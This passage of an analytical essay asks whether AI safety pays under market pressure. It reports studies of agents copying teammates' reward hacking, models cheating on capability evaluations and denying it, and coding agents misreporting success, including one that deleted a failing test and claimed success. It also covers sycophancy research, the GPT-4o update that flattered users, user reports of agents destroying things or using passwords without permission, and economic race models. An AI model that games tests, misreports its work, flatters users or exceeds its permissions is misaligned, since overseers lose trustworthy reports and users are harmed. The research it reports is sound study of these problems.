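Sometimes nobody has thought to test a system in the conditions where it will be used. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheat was labelled "accepted", 94% of the teammates who saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that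 tested one agent and then deployed a team of them could therefore underestimate how often they would cheat.

Models also cheat on capability tests, which makes the scores less reliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. CAISI, its American counterpart, found agents gaming the graders in its own tests. Evaluators can't rely on models to tell them when they have cheated. When AISI tested five models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

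Estimates of how common cheating is depend heavily on how thoroughly people look for it. An earlier US government audit found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs, while in Kouremetis's study about 15% of all attempts passed by cheating. Strict instructions not to cheat helped, but four models cheated more when given them.

### What buyers notice for themselves

Buyers of AI systems know more about quality than the buyers in Akerlof's model, because they use the product every day and many of its faults are obvious. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints that users posted publicly about AI agents. The largest category is overeagerness, in which an agent does more than the user wanted. Users also reported agents that destroyed things or used passwords without permission. Nearly 80% of the incidents did little or no lasting harm,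 so most of these users learned about a fault with little loss and could have switched to another product.

These reports are unverified, come from people who chose to complain, and cover only what somebody noticed. Backdoors, which are secret ways into a program, make up 0.4% of the reports. They may be very rare, or users may be bad at finding them. Flattery is easy to miss because people tend to enjoy it.

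Some faults are easy to overlook because the agent reports success. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions of people using agents to write software. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported with a green tick that it had converted the tests. At that rate, a programmer who ran 50 sessions a month would encounter about one such case a month, and would have to check the work to notice it.

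Expert buyers do check the systems they use. Some of the sessions in Zhang's study came from the coding agents of Transluce, which carried it out. Testing an agent on a firm's own work has some advantages over using a public benchmark. The developer can't have trained the model on the test, the tasks are the ones the firm cares about, and the model is less likely to recognise a test that looks like ordinary work. Other customers can benefit if the experts publish their results or switch suppliers. This should work well for frequent faults that cost the buyer money, but a firm has much less reason to pay for tests of whether its agent would help a stranger make a weapon.

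Public information is also improving quickly. Laws in some American states now require developers to publish some of what they know, and outside reviewers are getting better terms. For METR's October review, Anthropic kept the right to veto publication. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), the company said on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, with no veto over their risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact confidential details, but METR can now disclose that it has done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. A bank about to sign a large contract can ask what was redacted, but most people who pay for a chatbot will never know that anything was.

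## Which AI systems users and businesses prefer

Experiments on personal advice, a common use of AI, mostly suggest that people prefer harmful systems to harmless ones. Most buyers will never read a safety test, but everyone who uses a chatbot can judge how it responds to them. If users preferred harmless systems, their everyday choices would reward safety even without good tests.

### Advice that agrees with the user

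*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common it is and what it does to people. They gave 11 models thousands of prompts in which a user described something they had done or might do. On general requests for advice, the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The human rate was 39%, and a chart in the paper shows the models' rates as differences from it, so the 49% seems to mean percentage points. In that case, the models affirmed nearly nine actions in ten. (These rates leave out answers that took no clear side.)

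The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum's users had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The flattery often sounds neutral. In one example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a user had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model answered that this seemed to stem from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

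Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, and registered their plans in advance. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds of chat. The table compares people who got support with people who got criticism, in the first experiment and the third:

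| Participants' ratings | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

For real conflicts, the 25% increase amounts to about one point on a seven-point scale, and the 10% decrease to half a point. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its support changed their judgement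 just as much. Labelling replies as "written by AI" would therefore probably not reduce this effect.

According to Stanford's summary, participants judged the supportive and critical AIs to be objective at the same rate. This is worrying because people who mistake flattery for a fair opinion have no reason to seek another. But the critical AI wasn't objective either. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that in the live chats they instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. A preference for the supportive AI in those chats therefore doesn't show that people prefer flattery to balanced advice.

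In one of the studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled AIs, then picked one to continue with. One AI supported the user, one stayed impartial and one challenged them. People chose the supportive AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

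The remaining 45.4% chose an AI that didn't flatter them, so a developer selling frank advice could have many customers. The market could therefore offer both kinds of AI, but the people who most need to hear that they are wrong might not buy the frank one.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom talked regularly with one of the three AIs. By the end, users of the supportive AI were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. But they rated their conversations as more helpful throughout, so their experience gave them little reason to switch.

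### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company that asks its users which version they like can run into the same problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Before release, the company's automated tests generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who tried the update seemed to like it.

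Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its launch process included no test for it. Users liked the update, and the company chose to release it despite a few experts' unease.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

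Users' approval probably helped cause the problem as well as hide it. The update added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

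The episode partly supports the optimistic view, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days and was watching user feedback, among other signals. But OpenAI's account doesn't mention customers leaving. The company chose to overrule its own A/B test results on users' preferences. It has since promised to block launches over such problems even when A/B tests look good. A developer with less money, or one whose income depends more on how long people chat, might find that promise harder to keep. Some users also remained very fond of GPT-4o and protested when OpenAI later removed it.

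Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem of AI flattery, because flattery brings users back. But their experiments measured whether people intended to return after one conversation, and people who like a product on the first day may tire of it within a month.

### Wanting a system and benefiting from it

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this over four weeks with 2,028 UK adults. They found a pattern in an open-weight model's internal activity that made it seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing feelings or showing interest in them. By adding or subtracting this pattern in different amounts, they made five versions of the model that ranged from cold and formal to intensely friendly. Each participant talked to one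 version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. They never rated the friendly versions as more helpful. This is some evidence that people correct their first impressions with experience.

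People's attachment lasted even as their enjoyment faded. Those with a friendly version felt sadder when their conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and became more interested in having an AI companion in future. After four weeks, their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had talked to a cold version.

Kirk and colleagues describe this as a gap between "liking" and "wanting". Over the month, 23% of all participants grew more attached to their AI while enjoying it less. This also happened with the cold versions, so friendliness explains only part of it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person shows the pattern for every 23 who get a friendly version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional topics. Another 45% of participants came to both like and want their AI more, which looks like ordinary satisfaction.

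Users preferred a moderately friendly version to the most intensely friendly one, so a developer that followed demand would stop well before the extreme, but near the level of friendliness that produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues measured 100 models on the same scale and found that the typical 2025 release was already fairly close to that level.

The trial found no mental health benefit from friendliness, but it did not find harm either. Four weeks may be too short to tell. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, which suggests that lonely people turn to chatbots for company and that this may make them lonelier over time.

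Which answers people prefer can also depend on what they are asked to consider. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), users who gave only their immediate preference, which is all a thumbs-up button records, favoured a model's original answers over those of a retrained version. When the researchers asked them to take self-discovery into account, more of them chose the retrained version, though not a clear majority.

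### Products that people use and would pay to be rid of

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called *revealed preference*. By this reasoning, a product that millions of people use when they could easily stop must make them better off. The inference can fail for flattering chatbots because people may misjudge what is good for them. It can also fail when everybody judges their own interests correctly, if each person's choice depends on what others are doing.

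Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, describe an experiment on this with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked users of TikTok and Instagram how much money they would need to leave the platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The researchers could later make students a real offer based on their answers, so exaggerating didn't pay. They then asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students at their university to leave together. These are the averages for current users:

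| Platform | Payment needed to leave alone | Would pay for everyone to leave |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $55 | $24 |
| Instagram | $47 | $6 |

The two TikTok figures are consistent if being left out makes people worse off. Compared with a campus where no one has TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off when everyone has it. If that user quits while everyone else stays, they lose another $55, which leaves them $79 worse off. Staying is therefore sensible even for someone who would rather TikTok didn't exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*. When they asked users who felt this way why they stayed, the most common answer was a fear of missing out.

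Students who didn't use the platforms were willing to pay even more, on average, to have them switched off. This is direct evidence of an externality, because other people's use made these students worse off. As a check, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which aren't social. The average student wanted those to exist, so the results probably don't come from a general dislike of phones or technology companies.

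Users disagreed a lot around the averages in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024). About 60% of TikTok users would pay something for everyone to leave the platform, but only 46% of Instagram users would. The size of the trap also depends on how the question is asked. When the researchers simply asked TikTok users whether they would prefer a world without TikTok, only 33% said yes. The sample was not typical either, because only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in a study that might require them to leave a platform.

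Even so, the experiment shows that a choice reveals only which of the available options a person prefers. Each student could use TikTok or be left out, but none could choose a campus without TikTok. The same could happen with AI at work. An illustrator who wishes that nobody had an image generator might still subscribe to one, because clients have come to expect drawings within a day and she doesn't want to be the only illustrator without it.

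We can only guess how common this is with AI, since the experiment was about students and social media. Bursztyn and colleagues also have some survey evidence that many people would like companies to release new versions of certain products less often. If that were also true of AI, people might keep buying each new model while wishing all developers would slow down.

### What business buyers reward

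Companies have better reasons than private users to care about reliability. An AI agent's mistakes cost them money, they can test a product on their own work before buying it, and they gain little from software that flatters them. Safer systems are therefore probably more likely to sell better among businesses than among private users.

The best independent evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers can use models from nearly every developer and switch between them by changing a line of text. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyses its weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026. The paper compares each model's share of use with its price, speed and estimated capability, using independent benchmark scores for the capability estimates.

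Buyers cared much more about capability than price. A capability advantage of one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely the models' scores vary) multiplied a model's share by about 15, while a 10% higher price went with only about 7% less use. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer models from other companies.

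These estimates give a rough idea of how much demand a developer might lose by making a model safer. If an extra safeguard made a model refuse or fail slightly more often, lowering its measured capability by a tenth of a standard deviation, its share would fall by about 24%, unless buyers valued the safeguard for its own sake. To regain that share through price alone, the developer would have to charge about a third less. This price cut is probably an overestimate, because expensive models may have advantages that are missing from the data, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. A safeguard that didn't reduce capability would avoid this loss of share.

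Buyers who want more capable models partly want more reliable ones, because a model that gets more tasks right makes fewer mistakes. OpenRouter's buyers therefore seem to reward one kind of safety, the absence of errors that they would notice and suffer from. Benchmark scores are much weaker evidence of whether a model cheats when nobody is checking, or how readily it helps a criminal.

*State of AI* (2026), a study conducted with OpenRouter, goes further and interprets the heavy use of expensive models as a "preference for quality and reliability". It found that a 10% lower price went with less than 1% more use. But expensive models are often more capable, and simply comparing price with use doesn't separate the effect of price from that of capability. The data would look much the same if buyers cared only about capability.

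Zhang and colleagues found that loyalty also varied by use. A frontier model lost half its share of programming work in nine weeks, but took about seven months to lose half its share of role-play, in which people chat with a fictional character. The attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured may not explain this difference, because frontier models kept their share of translation work even longer, and few people grow attached to a translation tool. Progress on benchmarks may matter less for translation and role-play than for programming.

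This evidence doesn't settle whether safer models sell better. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of demand includes no measure of safety. It accounts for differences between developers, but it can't separate a company's reputation for safety from its brand and everything else customers like about it. Gray Swan's cheating scores could help measure safety, but they only became public in December 2026, after the sales data end.

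OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and the apps that developers sell directly to the public. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) put the marketplace's total revenue at just over $200,000 a day in April 2025. OpenRouter's customers chose a service built for easy switching, and many use several models at once. A bank that has spent months checking one model would probably switch more slowly, and might well give more weight to safety.

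Even with better data, simply comparing safety scores with sales could mislead. A rich developer may be able to afford both better safety work and more capable models, and its models could sell well for their capability alone. A more convincing test would compare a model's sales before and after an outsider published a bad safety result, while its price and capability stayed the same. If buyers left, it would also matter whether the result was about harm to them or to other people.

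## How a race between developers changes the safety they choose

The buyers on OpenRouter moved quickly to more capable models, so a developer that delays a model to make it safer can expect to lose customers to a competitor. This puts developers in a *race*, a contest in which being first or ahead brings a large reward and taking care slows a competitor down. Researchers have used mathematical models to work out how much safety developers would give up in a race, and what would make them give up less.

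### A race between two developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a simple model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each developer has a capability level and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

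A developer values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the developer gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 the developer doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity need not involve dislike. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a company may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster simply because coming first brings no great advantage.

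Suppose that two developers know each other's capabilities and that one has a lead of *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*. It compares two options:

- If it overtakes, its AI works with a probability of just under *s* − *d*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *d*.
- If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower then gets 1 − *e*. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*).

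The follower is indifferent when *s* − *d* = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = *d*/*e*. The follower would gain by overtaking if the leader were any safer, and the leader would take an unnecessary risk by being less safe, so the leader chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or full safety if *d*/*e* is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule for the best developer's lead over the second best, however many others there are.

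With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. The follower could overtake only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would be worth less to it than the 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5) it expects from staying behind. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

In the 60% case, both developers would be better off if both took full precautions. The leader's expected value would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. But if the leader took full precautions, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8, which would give the follower an expected value above 0.5. The leader knows this, so it cuts its own safety first. Both developers already judge the danger correctly, so better information about the risk wouldn't solve this collective action problem.

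### More developers and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each developer's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a developer's score, so a maximum of 2 means that skill can matter twice as much as recklessness. With that maximum and enmity of 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What developers know | Two developers | Five developers |
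|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More developers usually means more danger. When everyone's capability is known, the danger grows because the top two developers tend to be closer in capability, and a leader with a smaller lead has to give up more safety to stay ahead. In this example, the average gap between the top two is 0.67 with two developers and 0.33 with five.

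Adding developers can lower the risk instead of raising it when skill matters a great deal and each developer knows only its own capability. Only weak developers then have a reason to take risks, and a weak developer is less likely to win against four others than against one. With a maximum capability of 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two developers to about 1.3% with five.

The danger also increases when developers know how capable they or their rivals are. A developer that knows a rival is just behind also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race, while one that knows nothing about capabilities can expect the same cut to improve its chances only slightly. Developers who know nothing are always the safest in this model, but knowing everyone's capability is sometimes safer than knowing only their own. If the maximum capability and enmity are both 0.5, the risk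 with two developers is 78% when each knows only its own capability and 67% when they know both.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors make a race more dangerous. They study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms split the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe.

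Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose a firm values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at −100, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whether or not it joins the race. If it stays out, its expected value is −40. If it joins four equal rivals, it also has a 12% chance of winning (one fifth of the 60% chance that there is no catastrophe), which raises its expected value to −28. The firm does better by joining, though every firm would prefer that nobody raced.

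Dziuda gives this reasoning in a University of Chicago article (UChicago Harris, 2026), which suggests it could explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology while spending billions on it. It is a weaker excuse for a leading developer than for a small one, because a leading developer would probably reduce the risk by staying out.

The same cutoff determines whether limiting developers' resources helps. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous if there are many. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only two or three developers.

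### Races in which developers can respond to each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each developer chooses its safety level once and can't react to what the others do. Real developers make many decisions over several years. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two developers that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. A disaster can happen at any time, but only while the most capable AI is above a safety threshold, which rises steadily as researchers learn how to handle more capable AI. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits.

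Two developers at the threshold can race at full speed or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as the threshold rises. Suppose that a month of full-speed development raises a developer's own profits by 2% and lowers its rival's by 1%, and that safety advances half as fast as capability can. By pacing together, each developer gives up profit growth of half of 1% a month. By pacing alone, it gives up half of 2%. If the risk of disaster above the threshold is constant, there are three possibilities:

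| Monthly risk of disaster above the threshold | What self-interested developers do |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.5% | Race, because even pacing together costs them more than it saves |
| 0.5% to 1% | Race if each expects the other to race, or pace if each expects the other to pace |
| More than 1% | Pace, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did |

In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. Here *g* is the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of full speed, *α* is the rate at which a developer's progress raises its own profits, and *β* is the rate at which that progress lowers its rival's profits.

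This gives the optimistic view some support, since developers that care only about profit may slow down without a law or a treaty. In the middle range, as with Carlsmith's two countries, each developer's choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do. But the developers race when the monthly risk is low, and even a 0.3% monthly risk adds up to about a 51% chance of a disaster within twenty years. They accept this because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also counted the harm to everyone else.

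Faster safety research lowers the level of risk at which developers choose to pace. If safety could advance at 90% of full speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.1% and 0.2%, and the same monthly risk of 0.3% would be enough to make developers pace. But if the best model is already far above the threshold, the leader would lose too much by pausing long enough for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing.

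Secrecy makes pacing harder. While a new model is in internal use, rivals may not notice that its developer has sped up. By the time they do, the developer has a lead they can't easily close. In the example, if developers discount future profits by 1.5% a month and the monthly risk is 0.55%, pacing breaks down when the delay exceeds about ten months. At a monthly risk of 0.7%, pacing holds even with a delay of nearly four years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, such as METR's, could shorten the delay.

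This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that more information increased the danger. But in their model developers can't respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close only gives a developer a reason to cut safety. If developers can respond, each knows that its rival would notice it speeding up and do the same, which makes speeding up less attractive.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, is less encouraging about transparency. It assumes that a developer that stops can never start again, so each would like to stop second, after making sure that the other has stopped. Faster detection reduces what a developer loses by waiting, so a moderate improvement in transparency can prevent both from stopping early. Stopping at once makes sense again only when detection becomes fast enough.

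Trust also matters in *Racing to Ruin*. Each developer may suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, two sensible developers race until disaster strikes, even though each would have stopped if it had been sure the other was sensible. Developers are therefore more likely to slow down if they can pause temporarily first, because a developer that has misjudged its rival can start again.

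### The prize and the shared risk

A racing developer has two reasons to go faster than the industry as a whole would want. It hopes to win customers from its rivals, and it bears only part of the danger its speed adds. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each reason matters.

The model follows three developers from the point when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to the point when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If the developers race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. These two figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than measurements. Gan compares the race with a common rule that binds all three developers and maximises their total profits, under which the period would last 69 months and the risk would be 6%.

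The incentives can be compared by asking how much safer a month's delay would have to make the world before a developer accepted it. Under the common rule, the answer is a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together), to make up for earning profits a month later. A racing developer demands about 8.3 points, which consist of:

- 0.25 points for the later profits
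- 0.5 points because it bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds
- 7.5 points because a month's delay makes it less likely to win the market.

Gan then removes the two competitive incentives one at a time:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| Each developer bears all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
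| Speed doesn't affect who wins the market | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the prize for speed alone achieves 91% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would bring. But if each developer already bears all the harm from its own research, removing the prize adds only 39% of that reduction. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other. A developer that bears a third of the harm gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the harm as one that bears all of it. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. This share falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%.

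These percentages depend on an assumption and are not estimates of the real industry. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then worked out how strong the prize must be to make them do so. If the race lasts less than about 13 months, no prize fits that assumption. The model also leaves out what developers earn from customers during the race. The conclusion that both incentives matter seems fairly safe, but there isn't yet enough data to determine which matters more.

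The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, as UChicago Harris describes it, is more hopeful, because rivals respond to a believable promise of caution by slowing down too. In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with what every surviving developer keeps, they respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

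Better safety research makes developers go faster, which cancels part of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept their original speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it would fall only to 66%. Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026 to have a similar weakness, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

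An unexpected remedy is for developers to publish everything they discover about capabilities immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers would publish late or keep some work secret, and Gan warns that foreign rivals would read the results too. The only danger in the model is loss of control, so it leaves out the help that published discoveries might give to criminals.

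### An experiment with human players

All these results assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their game builds on a model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers that ignore safety save money and move faster but risk a disaster of their own. The main analysis covers 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs.

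Each player represented a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. When it ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the points.

Unsafe choices increased the chance of a setback, in which a winning player lost everything they had earned in the race. That chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe, and proportionally lower for a player who chose it less often. A player in the 90% group who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds, against a rival who never did, would win the race with only a 10% risk of a setback. This helps to explain why Unsafe was tempting even in that group.

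Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected players' general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict their choices in the race, but it did not.

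The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people played. That group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other groups. So people seem to have responded somewhat to risk, but not to the difference between a high risk and a very high one.

The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players tended to copy their rivals. In one version of the analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

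The paper offers only weak evidence that players who fall behind choose Unsafe more often, though its title emphasises falling behind. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe than those who were ahead. This difference is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler version that doesn't separate players by their last moves, those who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though that could be chance.

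In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the race models hurts everyone. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how players would have treated a danger to others. Every player also had a rival, and without a group of people who played alone, we can't say how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition.

Language models are not yet a good substitute for human players. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the same game and found large differences between them. Models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the game, and their choices could change when the researchers presented the same game differently.

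### When competition leads to more safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer leading a race still takes full precautions if its lead is at least as large as the enmity between it and its rival. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough, because the follower would have to halve its own safety to overtake and would do just as well by letting the leader win. The leader's caution therefore depends on the size of its lead compared with what a rival could gain by cutting corners. For this reason, they suggest favouring research directions in which recklessness brings little extra speed.

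Developers also take fewer risks when coming first is worth less. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a head start on the odds of winning the market would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Developers could reduce the stakes themselves with a windfall clause, a promise to share exceptionally large profits. For the two developers with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the risk was 80%. If the winner had to give the loser 40% of the prize and the leader chose safety *s*, overtaking would be worth 0.6(*s* − 0.2) to the follower and staying behind 0.4*s*. The leader could then raise its safety to 0.6 without giving the follower a reason to overtake, and the risk would fall to 40%.

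Liability gives a developer a reason to care whether it or somebody else causes a disaster. Suppose that, in the same example, whoever causes a disaster must pay a penalty as large as the prize. Overtaking is then worthwhile for the follower only if its safety level is above 0.5, meaning its AI is more likely than not to work. The leader can therefore choose 0.7 without being overtaken, and the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 30%. The penalty has this effect only if the developer would survive the disaster and be able to pay.

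Buyers who value safety can make careful development profitable. In these race models, safety work only takes time or money, but in practice some of it also improves the product in ways buyers notice. When buyers can't easily see a danger, whether it is profitable to prevent it depends largely on how often someone exposes such dangers.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which, each round, there is some chance that buyers find out about an unsafe developer and refuse its products, so that it earns nothing. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, a player who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival earned 2.4 points that round, compared with 1 point for choosing Safe. With those payoffs, and leaving the final prize aside, buyers would have to catch an unsafe developer more than 58% of the time for Safe to earn more on average. If the developer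 also lost 1 point each time they caught it, about 41% would be enough.

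## What AI companies have done under competition

In the race models, developers give up safety when a rival is close behind, and keep more of it when they have a clear lead or can see rivals slowing down. The leading AI companies have published rules that depend on what rivals do, and two of them slowed down in 2026, so we can now compare the models with some evidence.

### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

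Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then promises, such as applying stronger safeguards to any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. That promise applied regardless of what other developers did.

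In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

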